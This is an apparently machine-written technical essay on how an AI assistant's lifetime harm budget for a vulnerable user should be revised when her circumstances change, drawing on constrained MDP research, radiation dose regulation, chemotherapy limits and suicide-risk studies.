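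*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) extends the state used in Sauté RL to a language model writing an answer. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told language-model agents their total and remaining budget in words at every turn. The budgets limited computing resources, such as steps or calls to other software. Even so, with 36 steps allowed, the larger of two untrained models finished only 37% of its tasks within budget. Training that penalised overspending improved this considerably, including for budgets the agents had not met in training, but no method achieved perfect compliance.

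Lamb and colleagues also warn against pooling the limit over all budgets in training, because an agent can then exceed tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. An operator would probably give its most vulnerable users the tightest harm budgets, so it should check compliance at each budget separately. A harm budget is also harder to follow than their step budget. A computer can count steps exactly, but the harm from an answer to Hanna has to be estimated, and errors in that estimate carry over into every later calculation of her remaining budget.

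All these methods take the budget as given. Moeini and colleagues note that choosing one may require knowledge of the field or calibration. If someone changes Hanna's remaining budget from 30 to 15, a well-trained agent will become more cautious, and if someone changes it to 100, the agent will take more risks. It will respond this way whether the change reflects a crisis, a nursing degree, a typing error or an operator's wish to keep her talking. Rules about who may change the budget, and for what reasons, have to come from outside the model.

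## What exactly should be revised when the person changes?

Even if the operator is sure that Hanna has changed and knows by how much, it still has to decide what to do with a budget that the assistant has partly used. It could leave everything as it was (*carry-over*), apply the new vulnerability weight to future answers only (*forward revaluation*), apply it to both past and future answers (*full revaluation*), or cancel the past charges and grant a new budget (*fresh start*). From the same starting point, the number of further answers these rules allow can differ by more than a hundred.

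### Four rules, one example

Suppose Hanna's harm budget is 100 units, and the assistant has charged 60 of them, at 1 unit per risky answer. Then a crisis doubles the harm that such an answer does to her, so the weight w rises from 1 to 2.

With carry-over, the assistant still counts each answer as 1 unit and can give 40 more. Each of these actually does 2 units of harm, so her total reaches 60 + 80 = 140 units, although the assistant records 100. With forward revaluation, the assistant counts each new answer as 2 units and can give 20 more, for a total of 100. With full revaluation, it recounts the 60 old units as 120, which exceeds the budget by 20 before it gives another answer. With a fresh start, it gets 100 new units, enough for 50 answers at 2 units each, and the total reaches 160.

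Now suppose Hanna's circumstances improve instead, and each answer does half as much harm as before. In the table, B is the budget, S is the amount charged so far, and the harm totals count each answer at the weight that applied when the assistant gave it.

| Rule | Further answers | If the cost doubles | Total harm | If the cost halves | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | B − S | 40 | 140 | 40 | 80 |
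| Forward revaluation | (B − S) / w | 20 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Full revaluation | B / w − S | none | 60 | 140 | 130 |
| Fresh start | B / w | 50 | 160 | 200 | 160 |

The formula for full revaluation needs a short derivation. If n is the number of further answers, the rule requires

wS + wn ≤ B

and dividing both sides by w gives S + n ≤ B / w. Recounting every past charge therefore has the same effect as leaving the record alone and dividing the original budget by the new weight. In the crisis, this cuts Hanna's lifetime budget from 100 to 50. When the cost halves, it raises the budget to 200.

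The same formula shows that full revaluation overspends the budget whenever w is greater than B / S, which is about 1.67 in this example. Someone with only 10 units charged would still have some budget left after a crisis that made answers nine times as harmful, while someone with 90 units charged would be over budget if answers became just 1.2 times as harmful. Full revaluation is therefore hardest on people who have used the assistant for a long time.

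Forward revaluation is the only one of the four rules that keeps total harm at 100 in both cases. It does so for any weight because it counts each answer by the harm it does at the time. Carry-over is too loose when Hanna becomes more vulnerable and too strict when she becomes less so. A fresh start always permits a full budget on top of the harm already done, but it isn't always the most generous rule. If the crisis tripled the harm of an answer, a fresh start would allow 33 more answers and carry-over would allow 40.

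### Harm that is over and harm that still has effects

The case for forward revaluation is that a later event, such as Hanna's divorce, doesn't change how much an earlier answer hurt. The constrained Markov decision process supports this view because its costs depend on the state, which can include her circumstances. A designer who wrote those circumstances into the cost function at the start would get forward revaluation without revising anything. This differs from revising later only in that a planner who knew a crisis was possible would have kept some units back for it, while an operator who learns of the crisis only when it comes can't recover the units already used.

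Radiation protection offers a precedent. The same absorbed energy counts 20 times as much if it comes from alpha particles as from X-rays, and a dose to the lungs counts 12 times as much as an equal dose to the skin. When the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) changed some of these weights in its 1990 recommendations, it advised against correcting earlier doses and said to add them unchanged to doses assessed with the new weights. In Publication 92, ICRP (2003) repeated its advice against correcting individuals' historical estimates.

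The weights changed because scientists had learned more about radiation, not because the workers' bodies had changed. The old doses were arguably wrong when employers recorded them, whereas Hanna's old charges were right at the time. There was therefore more reason to correct the doses than there is to correct her charges, which makes the precedent stronger in one way. But ICRP gave its advice partly for convenience. It warned that changes in the weights can cause confusion, and it intended the weighted dose for protection and for assessing risk in general terms. It said that the unweighted dose and population-specific data are sometimes better for estimating what a known exposure will do to a known population. Similarly, a clinician who wants to know what thirteen years of answers have done to Hanna should read the answers rather than rely on the total.

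ICRP also attached the condition that people should not add its weighted doses to doses that use different weights. A comment on the US Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities and Occupational Radiation Protection* (2007) raised this problem for employees who worked partly under the department's rules and partly under another regulator's. Both doses counted towards the department's limit, and the commenter asked how to total them if the weights differed. The department agreed that employers would need guidance. An operator that took over Hanna's record from another company would face the same question.

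Full revaluation has a precedent in medicine. Doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, can damage the heart, and the risk grows with the total dose. In its prescribing information, Pfizer therefore tells doctors to include earlier doses of related drugs in the total. According to MIMS, a drug reference for clinicians, heart failure may occur as the total approaches 550 milligrams per square metre of body surface, or at a lower total, such as 400, in patients who have had radiotherapy around the heart.

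Treating those two figures as caps shows where forward revaluation goes wrong. Radiotherapy lowers the cap from 550 to 400, which amounts to weighting each milligram by 550 / 400, or 1.375. Suppose a patient has already received 300 milligrams per square metre when she has the radiotherapy. Full revaluation leaves her 400 − 300 = 100. Forward revaluation leaves her 250 / 1.375, or about 182, for a total of 482, well above the 400 at which her heart is in danger. It fails because the radiotherapy affects a heart that already carries the effects of the first 300. Such a change can also come during treatment. *Surviving Cancer without a Broken Heart* lists weakened heart function at any time before or during treatment among the factors that raise the risk.

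The revision should therefore depend on whether the old charges stand for harm that is over or for something in the person that the new situation makes worse. When Hanna was 17, an alarming answer made her lose a week's sleep, and that harm is over. But suppose that many conversations at 16 left her believing that other people can't be trusted. That belief might do little harm for years and a great deal during a divorce. Full revaluation suits the charge for the belief, but it would also double the charge for the lost sleep.

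An operator could revalue only the part of the past that still has effects. If p is the share of past harm that persists and that the new situation worsens in proportion to w, the number of further answers is

( B − S × (1 + p(w − 1)) ) / w

Forward revaluation sets p, the share of past harm that persists, to 0, and full revaluation sets it to 1. If p is a quarter and the weight w is 2, Hanna's 60 units become 75 and the assistant can give 12 more answers. If p is more than two thirds, the total exceeds the budget. But p would be a guess, since there are no good measurements even of w.

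The doxorubicin figures also suggest that a weight may be too simple. *Mitochondrial-Targeted Therapy for Doxorubicin-Induced Cardiotoxicity* cites a study in which 5% of patients had heart failure at a total of 400 milligrams per square metre, 26% at 550 and 48% at 700. Going from 400 to 550 added 21 percentage points, about four times as much as the first 400. Where earlier harm makes new harm worse, the amount deducted for an answer should rise with the total already deducted. The model can do this because its state already includes the remaining budget. However, an operator that increased the deduction for this reason and also recounted past harm would count some of the same damage twice.

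Full revaluation also erases the extra harm done during a temporary change. Suppose the crisis raises the weight to 1.5. The 60 old units become 90, and the assistant gives six more answers at 1.5 each. When the crisis ends and the weight returns to 1, the rule counts all the answers at the ordinary weight, for a total of 66 units, which leaves 34 in the budget. Hanna has actually suffered 69 units, so the record is missing 3. A permanent improvement can also erase past harm. When Hanna qualifies as a nurse, full revaluation halves the harm counted for advice about drugs that she received as a schoolgirl. Her training may have corrected a mistaken belief that the advice left her with, but it can't undo a bad week she had at 16.

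Carry-over can be right if the operator allowed for change when it decided how much harm to count for each answer. Suppose it expected an answer to do 0.8 units of harm in four years out of five and 1.8 in the fifth. The average is 1, so counting 1 every year gives about the right total. If the operator then counts 1.8 in the bad year and still counts 1 in the others, it overcounts the harm by 16%. This assumes that Hanna asks about as many risky questions in a bad year as in a good one. If she asks more, which seems likely, carry-over undercounts the harm. A practical advantage of carry-over is that nobody has to detect the change.

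The best reason for a fresh start is that Hanna may have recovered from old harms. The total can't fall when she recovers, so the only way to recognise her recovery is to cancel charges. But people heal gradually, and it would be a coincidence if all the old harm disappeared on the day her circumstances changed. Each fresh start also lets the assistant do up to B more harm, so k of them raise the limit to (k + 1) × B. If the operator granted one when Hanna turned 18, another when she qualified as a nurse and a third when her marriage ended, a budget of 100 would permit 400 units of harm.

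Forward revaluation therefore seems the best default, because it keeps the original promise about total harm and needs no new claim about the past. Operators should have evidence that past harm persists before revaluing it, or that it has gone before cancelling it.

### Limits that change over time

Decision theorists model changing environments as *non-stationary* CMDPs, in which the rewards, costs and effects of the agent's actions may differ from one episode, such as a car journey or course of treatment, to the next. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, mention automated medical care, where people's behaviour changes over time and a system that fails to adapt could quickly break its safety limit. Their agent is given in advance the total amount of change to expect, and it restarts its estimates at regular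 intervals so that old data doesn't distort them.

This seems close to Hanna's case, but the guarantee concerns a different quantity. If hₘ is the harm in episode m and bₘ is the limit for that episode, Ding and Lavaei's measure of violation amounts to

max( 0, (h₁ − b₁) + (h₂ − b₂) + … )

They state the constraint for a benefit that must not fall too low, but a limit on harm has the same structure. Because the formula sums over episodes before taking the maximum, an episode under its limit offsets one that went over. They justify this with supply chains and energy systems, where supply and demand only need to balance in the long run. They also note that an agent that doesn't know the changing constraint in advance may be unable to meet it in every episode.

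That reasoning fits one person's injuries poorly. Suppose the assistant may do Hanna 10 units of harm a year, and it does 110 in the first year and none in the next ten. Over eleven years the limits add up to 110, so the violation is zero. A power company can make up for a shortage with a later surplus, but ten harmless years don't undo what happened to Hanna in the first. A lifetime budget of 100 would be exceeded in the first year. It also lets the harm vary from year to year, but once the total passes 100, later harmless years can't bring it back down.

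*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) mentions patient safety as patients' behaviour varies, and proves that its method achieves "zero constraint violation". Here too, violation is summed over episodes and averaged over chance, so good episodes can cancel bad ones. The main theorem also requires more than 10²¹ episodes, even in the smallest possible problem. Proofs of this kind are often pessimistic, and the method may do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't cover the few thousand conversations that one person might have.

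At each restart, their algorithm discards its estimates of how actions turn out, because the environment may have changed, but keeps its running account of how far it has fallen short of the constraint. An assistant could do the same with Hanna's harm budget. What it learned when she was 16 about which replies calm her down may be useless now that she is 29, so it can relearn this without giving itself a new budget.

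### Limits that do not cancel

Other researchers have rejected the cancelling. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes a measure that allows "error cancellations" from a stricter one that does not, and Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, say that they do not consider such compensation safe in practice. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, give the plainest reason, which is that avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash. The stricter measure takes the maximum before the sum:

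max(0, h₁ − b₁) + max(0, h₂ − b₂) + …

For Hanna's eleven years this gives 100 where the first measure gave zero.

Stradi and colleagues apply the stricter measure to constraints that change, and prove that violations grow roughly like √T + C, where T is the number of episodes. C is the total amount, over all episodes, by which the rewards or the costs differ from the fixed set of values that fits them best. The guarantee is therefore weaker for lasting changes than for brief ones. Suppose each conversation is an episode, and one kind of answer normally has an expected cost of 0.1. If a crisis raises that cost to 0.2 for 20 of 1,000 conversations, it adds 2 to C. If the cost rises to 0.2 halfway through and stays there, it adds 50. Over 10,000 conversations, the same lasting change adds 500, so the guaranteed limit on the average violation per conversation doesn't shrink toward zero as the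 relationship continues.

Ding and Lavaei's measure of change suits a lasting shift better because it adds up the differences between consecutive episodes, so a single permanent change counts once. Unfortunately, their guarantee lets good years cancel bad ones.

A newer result removes C. In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) allow costs to change arbitrarily between episodes and name users' preferences as one possible cause. Their bound on non-cancelling violation grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes roughly doubles it.

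Stradi and colleagues assume that after each episode the agent learns that episode's full cost function, including the costs of actions it didn't take. For Hanna, an assistant would have to find out after every conversation how much each possible answer would have hurt her. They also measure the algorithm's usefulness against the best single policy that meets the limit in every episode. That policy must be cautious enough for Hanna's worst night, so the guarantee covers little more than the usefulness of an assistant that always treats her as if she were in crisis. A more demanding benchmark isn't available in general. They cite a 2009 proof that when constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep its violations low while earning nearly as much reward as a policy that meets the limits only on average.

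None of this work starts from a partly used lifetime budget, so none of it directly compares the four rules. But all of these measures calculate the harm in each episode with the cost function in force at the time, and none recalculates the harm from earlier episodes when that function changes. In that respect they follow forward revaluation, although as a convention and without an argument for it.

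### A shield that tightens when conditions worsen

Tomashevskiy's method, the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, does start from a partly spent budget. Before each action, it calculates the largest cost it will accept:

τₜ = g × Rₜ / (T − t)

As before, Rₜ is the remaining budget, T − t is the number of steps left, and g is the context factor, which falls when conditions look risky. (The original formula also has a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) If the agent's proposed action would use more of the budget than τₜ, the shield replaces it with a safer fallback.

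On average, the shield prevented a smaller share of collisions when traffic conditions changed more, which is when a harm budget would depend on it most. Across the four driving tasks, it prevented an average of about 98% of collisions in stable conditions and 87 to 88% in the two most changeable settings. The weakest result was for merging onto a motorway in the most changeable traffic, where the collision rate fell only from 0.025 to 0.020. The experiments used few random seeds and the results varied widely, so single figures like this one are unreliable.

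The context factor acts like a vulnerability weight only in deciding which answers the shield blocks. Halving the largest acceptable cost blocks the same answers as doubling the cost of each one. But an answer that passes the test in a crisis still reduces the remaining budget by its ordinary cost, so the record follows carry-over.

The difference is large in Hanna's example. She has 40 units and, say, 40 conversations left, all of them during the crisis, with g at one half. The first allowance is 0.5 units. If the assistant uses every allowance in full, 39.5 units remain for the next 39 conversations, so the second allowance is slightly higher. The allowances keep growing as the units held back are spread over fewer conversations, and in the last conversation the shield allows about 3.6 units. By then it has deducted 36 units from the budget, but the actual harm is 73 units. Hanna's total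 is 133, much closer to the 140 of carry-over than to the 100 of forward revaluation, so the context factor has delayed more harm than it has prevented. To keep the total at 100, the shield would also have to deduct the doubled harm from the remaining budget.

This matters less for a car. The shield's cost function measures how close the car comes to other vehicles, so the charges against its budget already reflect dense traffic. The charges against Hanna's budget would reflect her crisis only if someone included it in the cost function.

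The shield's guarantee also holds only if every situation has a fallback action whose harm is within the allowance. In the simulator, the shield picks the available manoeuvre with the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to another vehicle, and Tomashevskiy warns that more complex settings may need a better way to find a fallback. For an assistant, the obvious fallback is to refuse, which always fits the allowance if the operator measures harm against refusal. But when harm was measured against no conversation, answering Hanna on her night alone at 29 counted as 2.5 units and refusing as 5, so an allowance of 0.5 would leave the shield with no acceptable action.

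*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) makes a similar assumption. To meet a limit in every episode, including the first, its agent must already know one policy that meets the limit with room to spare. The constraint has a fixed average, so a policy that is safe at the start stays safe. When a person changes, a safe policy may not stay safe. Telling Hanna to sleep on a problem was safe when she was 27, but it may no longer be at 29, because she has stopped sleeping.

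## What if the revised budget is already spent?

If a crisis doubles the harm of each answer, full revaluation raises Hanna's charged total from 60 units to 120, which exceeds the budget of 100. Nothing the assistant does next can bring the total back under the limit, because no action can count as negative harm. Decision theorists call a limit *infeasible* when no available action can meet it.

Forward revaluation avoids this only if the operator learns of the crisis promptly. Suppose the assistant has charged 60 units when Hanna's marriage ends, and the operator finds out two months and 25 answers later. The recorded total is then 85 units, but each of those answers did 2 units of harm, so the true total is 110. A budget can also become impossible to meet while units remain. If 2 units are left on the night Hanna has nobody to call, the assistant will exceed the budget whether it answers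 (2.5 units) or refuses (5 units).

A constrained Markov decision process gives no guidance here because no policy meets the limit. It chooses only among policies that do, which *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training safe agents, calls the feasible policy set. Tracking the remaining budget doesn't help either. Brahmanage and Kumar's agent recalculates its budget from the remainder before each step, but Hanna's remainder is −10, which no policy can meet. Sauté RL's infinite penalty for overspending would give a cruel reply and a kind one the same score. The operator therefore needs a separate rule for this case.

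### Workers who declare a pregnancy

US radiation safety has had such a rule for decades. An adult worker may ordinarily receive up to 50 millisieverts (mSv) a year. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted for the harm it does. If a worker tells her employer in writing that she is pregnant, a limit of 5 mSv applies to the embryo or fetus for the whole pregnancy. By then she has been pregnant for weeks or months, and the dose may already be above 5 mSv.

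The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian uses of radioactive material, covers this case in *Dose equivalent to an embryo/fetus* (1991), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the text in force in July 2026, if the dose at declaration is above 5 mSv or within 0.5 mSv of it, the employer still complies as long as the rest of the pregnancy adds no more than 0.5 mSv. If D is the dose at declaration, the further dose allowed is therefore

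max( 5 − D, 0.5 )

The Department of Energy's rule for its own nuclear sites, *Limits for the embryo/fetus* (1993), sets the same limit but handles an excess differently. Once the dose has passed 5 mSv, the employer must not assign the worker to tasks where more exposure is likely (as of October 2024).

| Dose at declaration (mSv) | Further dose, NRC | Further dose, Department of Energy |
|---|---|---|
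| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.5 | No tasks likely to add any |

Both rules count exposure from conception, when there was first an embryo to harm, so they include exposure the worker received before declaring her pregnancy to her employer. By the same principle, Hanna's 25 answers would count at the crisis weight, because she was already in crisis when she received them. The rules don't count exposure from before conception, such as radiation the worker received two years earlier, because it did nothing to the embryo. Similarly, forward revaluation doesn't change how the answers Hanna received at 16 are counted.

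Material that stays in the body is an exception. In its *Health Physics Questions and Answers*, the NRC considers a worker who took in plutonium or americium during an accident at an earlier job. The dose this material gives the embryo counts towards the 5 mSv, and the employer should record it. But if the material caused an excess before the worker declared her pregnancy, the NRC would take no action, provided the employer allowed no more than 0.5 mSv afterwards. Under a companion answer, the employer is not in breach even if material the worker took in before declaring delivers more than 0.5 mSv afterwards. (The NRC is revising some of its guidance under executive orders on diversity programmes and gender, but the exception is in the regulation.) Hanna's belief that other people can't be trusted, which she formed at 16, is similar. An operator could record the harm it does her during the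 divorce without treating that harm as a new violation.

Excusing the employer for what came before the declaration makes sense because the stricter limit did not yet apply. According to the NRC's *Instruction Concerning Prenatal Radiation Exposure* (1999), the stricter limit doesn't apply when an employer merely suspects a pregnancy, since declaring it is the worker's choice. So the employer has no duty to look for signs. The excuse fits an AI operator less well, because its assistant reads what Hanna writes every evening. If the operator were excused for everything before it registered her crisis, it would have a reason to register the crisis late.

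The size of the cut doesn't carry over either. The NRC guide cites an estimate that exposure before birth carries two to three times the lifetime cancer risk of exposure in adulthood. Dividing the annual limit by that factor would give about 17 to 25 mSv, but the actual limit for the embryo is 5 mSv. The guide also gives a reason unrelated to sensitivity, which is that the embryo's exposure is involuntary. The stricter limit protects a new person, whereas Hanna is the same person before and after her divorce. A crisis that doubles the harm of an answer would not by itself justify cutting her budget by nine tenths.

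The exception can rarely matter in practice, because according to the same guide, about 93% of workers at commercial power reactors received less than 5 mSv in a year, so most could have declared a pregnancy at any point without being over the limit. An operator could get the same protection by keeping an assistant well below its harm budget. An assistant that plans to use all 100 units by the end of the relationship is much more likely to have already spent more than the revised budget when a crisis comes.

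### Borrowing from earlier years

Workers' doses are so low partly because of a principle called ALARA, which requires employers to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" and not merely under the limit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing ALARA with a graded approach, in which an employer adds protective measures as the dose passes set thresholds (*Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, 2026). McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

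The annual limit would stay at 50 mSv, but employers could let a worker exceed it by using unused dose from earlier years. The total for the current year and the previous four could reach 250 mSv, with no more than 100 mSv in any one year. The employer would have to authorise the extra dose in writing beforehand and tell the worker the estimated dose and its risks. The NRC argues that annual limits are in effect slices of a lifetime total, so exceeding one temporarily is safe if the long-term dose stays under control. A procedure for exceptional cases already allows doses above the annual limit, but it requires a worker's lifetime dose history, and employers have not used it since its introduction in 1991.

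The proposal is not yet in force. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which tracks the NRC's own schedule, lists publication on 15 July, the end of public comments on 31 August and a final rule on 17 February 2027. The NRC (2026) turned down Senator Patty Murray's request for more time for comments.

A lifetime harm budget already lets the assistant use in a bad year what it didn't use in a good one. The proposal's exceptions are more relevant. Declared pregnant women and minors could not receive the extra dose, and the 5 mSv limit for a pregnancy would not change. If an operator added yearly allowances to Hanna's budget, the equivalent rule would be that the assistant can't use units saved in quiet years to allow more harm while she is under 18 or in crisis.

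The proposal also shows that borrowing can easily weaken a cap. As worded, it requires a check of the five-year total only when an employer authorises extra dose, and that extra dose doesn't reduce what the worker may receive under the ordinary limit in later years. Someone who received 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100 mSv over five years would have used the full 250 mSv. The ordinary limit would still allow another 50 mSv in the sixth year, which would bring the total for the latest five years to 300 mSv. An agent with a harm budget would have to check the total before every answer, whether or not the answer drew on saved units.

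### When stopping is not safe

The Department of Energy's rule works because the employer can give the worker other work. A technician who moves from the reactor hall to an office for five months may lose interesting work, and the employer may be inconvenienced, but the embryo is no worse off. When an assistant stops talking to Hanna in a crisis, any harm from stopping falls on Hanna, whom the budget is supposed to protect. If refusing her does 5 units of harm, the operator has no safe duties to give the assistant instead.

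If the assistant can't stay within the revised budget, the operator could, for example, stop it, let it choose the least harmful action, or grant it a small reserve, as the NRC does.

Stopping is the easiest option to check and leaves the assistant no discretion. It is reasonable when the person has other help or when the subject can wait. Hanna, for example, can ask about her tax return next week or ask someone else.

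Choosing the least harmful action resembles a recovery step used in training safe agents. Many training methods allow only a small change to the policy at each update, so an agent that has gone over its limit may have no permitted update that brings it back. In that case, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) switches to a recovery step. If the average cost is too high, the step tries to reduce that first. If only the risk of unusually costly episodes is too high, it tries to reduce that risk. The agent returns to pursuing reward once both are within their limits, but the recovery steps do not guarantee that the risk will get there.

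This kind of recovery is easier than in Hanna's case because the training method has to make the policy safe from now on, and harm in earlier episodes doesn't count against later ones. Hanna's total will still be 110 however careful the assistant becomes.

Minimising harm alone can also lead to unhelpful answers. Suppose the assistant could send Hanna a short message with a helpline number, which would leave her at 44 by morning on the earlier scale of 100, 1 unit worse than no conversation. A proper answer does 2.5 units of harm but leaves her at 47 on average. The message is the least harmful action, but she would usually be better off with the answer. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses a similar problem in the recovery step. An earlier method used only the cost to return to a safe policy, while this one is also designed to lose as little reward as possible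 in the process. An assistant could likewise weigh how much an answer would help, but someone would have to decide how much extra harm that help is worth.

The least-harmful rule also doesn't limit total harm. The assistant can follow it and still send a message that does 1 unit of harm every night for a year, which adds 365 units to a budget that was already spent.

A reserve limits at least the more harmful answers. The NRC's 0.5 mSv is a tenth of the limit for the pregnancy, so Hanna's equivalent would be 10 units, enough for four proper answers at 2.5 units each. The table compares the rules over ten nights like the one above, with harm measured relative to having no conversation.

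| Rule once the budget is spent | Expected harm over ten nights | Average state next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every time | 50 | 40 |
| Send the helpline message every time | 10 | 44 |
| Use a reserve of 10 units, then refuse | 40 | 42.8 |
| Use a reserve of 10 units, then send the message | 16 | 45.2 |
| Ignore the budget and always answer | 25 | 47 |

Refusing does the most harm of the five rules, although it looks the most cautious. Ignoring the budget leaves Hanna best off on average, but about one night in ten ends at 20, and the budget was meant to limit repeated bad nights. The numbers are invented, and a helpline might do better than any of these rules if Hanna actually called it. If she had friends to ring, refusing might do no harm, and the case for a reserve would be much weaker.

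For someone in crisis, a reserve followed by the least harmful action seems the best of the three approaches, with stopping kept for subjects that can wait. The assistant should be able to use the reserve only for support and repair, because otherwise a reserve of 10 units just raises the budget to 110. The operator also has to limit how often it grants a reserve, since ten of them would allow another 100 units, as much as a fresh start. The operator could avoid some of this increase by holding back 10 of the original 100 units from the start, leaving 90 for ordinary answers. That would keep the total at 100 in many cases, but not if the operator discovers a crisis late and has to recount many answers.

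The reserve should probably also have a daily limit. Without one, Hanna could use all four answers on one bad night and get only helpline messages on the other nine nights. In its rule on declared pregnant workers, the NRC similarly tells employers to avoid large monthly swings in a worker's dose, and in its guide it asks them to justify any month above 1 mSv.

### Repairing the harm

If some of the reserve is for repair, the operator needs to know what makes a repair good. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) study this in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. In their main example, an agent installs a software update from a server that attackers have taken over, and the computer joins a network of hijacked machines. The agent could cut the network connection, remove the update, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. Li and colleagues define harm recovery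 as choosing, from the sequences of actions that end in a safe state, the one people would rate most highly.

To find out what people value in a recovery plan, the researchers asked 20 people with programming skills to compare plans and explain their choices. They drew eight qualities from the explanations: thoroughness, focus, likelihood of success, speed, prevention of a recurrence, avoidance of new harms, communication, and respect for the user's choices. They then collected 1,130 comparisons of pairs of plans. People generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. Communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more in scenarios about mental health support than in other scenarios.

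A model trained on these judgments then chose among an agent's candidate plans in 50 test tasks, such as recovering files or dealing with exposed personal data. Human raters preferred its recoveries to the unaided agent's by 120 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. This suggests that agents can get better at repair, and that an assistant repairing harm to Hanna should tell her plainly what went wrong and ask what she wants done about it.

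Much of the rest doesn't carry over from computers to people. The definition requires the sequence to end in a safe state. A computer often has one, such as last night's backup, but Hanna has no earlier version to restore. Li and colleagues also assume that a separate system has already detected the harm, and that each action has a definite effect on the computer. But harm to Hanna may take months to show, and nobody can be sure how she will respond to an apology.

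The preference for quick and narrow plans may also be wrong for Hanna. Such plans suit a hijacked computer, where every minute matters, but one targeted message is unlikely to change a habit of relying on the assistant that took years to form. The judges were also assessing written scenarios, not harm they had suffered, and they often disagreed. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, their agreement was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hanna's own view of what would help should therefore carry more weight than an average of other people's views.

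Repair also means more contact with the system that did the harm. It doesn't matter who removes bad software from a computer, but Hanna may not want to hear from the assistant again, and another conversation could deepen her reliance on it. Sometimes the best repair is to help her reach a friend or a clinician and then say less.

Successful repair can't earn units back, but it can reduce what a crisis adds. Suppose three quarters of the harm behind Hanna's 60 units persists and would double in the divorce. Partial revaluation then raises the charges to 105, which puts her 5 over the limit. If the assistant helps her give up some of the mistaken beliefs it encouraged, so that only half of the old harm persists, the charges come to 90. That leaves 10 units, minus any the repair itself uses. The operator would need evidence from someone other than the assistant that the beliefs had changed,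 since the assistant would otherwise be deciding when its own budget reopens.

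## Do a crisis, adulthood and new expertise need different rules?

The rules so far assign Hanna a new vulnerability weight for any change in her life. But turning 18, qualifying as a nurse and getting divorced differ in when the weight should start, when it should end and what it should cover.

| | Crisis | Adulthood | New expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the date known? | No, and the operator may learn of it weeks late | Yes, years ahead | The date of a qualification is known, but skill grows slowly before and after it |
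| Does the change reverse? | Usually, though it may come back | No | Rarely, although knowledge goes out of date |
| Which subjects does it touch? | Whatever the distress touches | Many at once, such as sex, violence and body image | One field |
| Who bears the harm of a mistake? | Mostly Hanna | Mostly Hanna | Hanna or other people, depending on the field |

If the operator knows the date of a change in advance, it can plan for it from the start and may not have to revise anything. A temporary change needs a rule for ending the revision. The range of subjects affects whether one weight is enough. Harm to other people doesn't belong in Hanna's budget.

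### How long a crisis lasts

The most detailed evidence is about suicidal thoughts, although many crises involve none. In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023), Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults who had recently had such thoughts. For 42 days, participants rated how strongly they wanted and intended to kill themselves, sometimes hours apart and sometimes every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. A person's intent to kill themselves helped predict their later intent for only two to three hours, while their desire to do so helped predict their later desire for about 20 hours.

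The estimates depended heavily on how often the researchers asked. Severe desire seemed to last 9.5 hours when they used only the prompts that came hours apart, but 1.4 hours when they used only the ten-minute prompts. An assistant that hears from Hanna once an evening could likewise mistake several short episodes for one long one.

A crisis can continue after an episode ends, so a calm morning isn't enough reason to lift a tightened budget. In the same study, stretches with no desire to die lasted only about 13 hours on average. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* describes theories that fit this pattern, in which vulnerability is lasting and acute danger develops within hours or minutes.

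That background can last for weeks or months. In *Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital*, Ryberg, Diep and colleagues (2026) surveyed 36 patients in Norway five times a day for ten days after they went home. The patients reported suicidal thoughts in 49% of completed surveys, though eight patients reported none. The average intensity did not fall over the ten days. *Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India* followed 14 outpatients for about 11 months on average, and the number of reports varied widely from month to month, even for the same person.

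The longest record comes from Finland, where Aaltonen, Sund and colleagues (2024), in *Variations in Suicide Risk and Risk Factors After Hospitalization for Depression*, followed patients for up to two years after 193,197 hospital stays between 1996 and 2017. The table gives the suicide rate at each stage. The last column converts that rate into a vulnerability weight, which starts at 2 and falls linearly with the suicide rate, reaching 1 at the second-year rate.

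| Time since leaving hospital | Suicides per 100,000 person-years | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 days | 6,062 | 2.00 |
| 4–7 days | 3,884 | 1.61 |
| 8–30 days | 2,474 | 1.36 |
| 31–90 days | 1,545 | 1.19 |
| 91–365 days | 758 | 1.05 |
| Second year | 478 | 1.00 |

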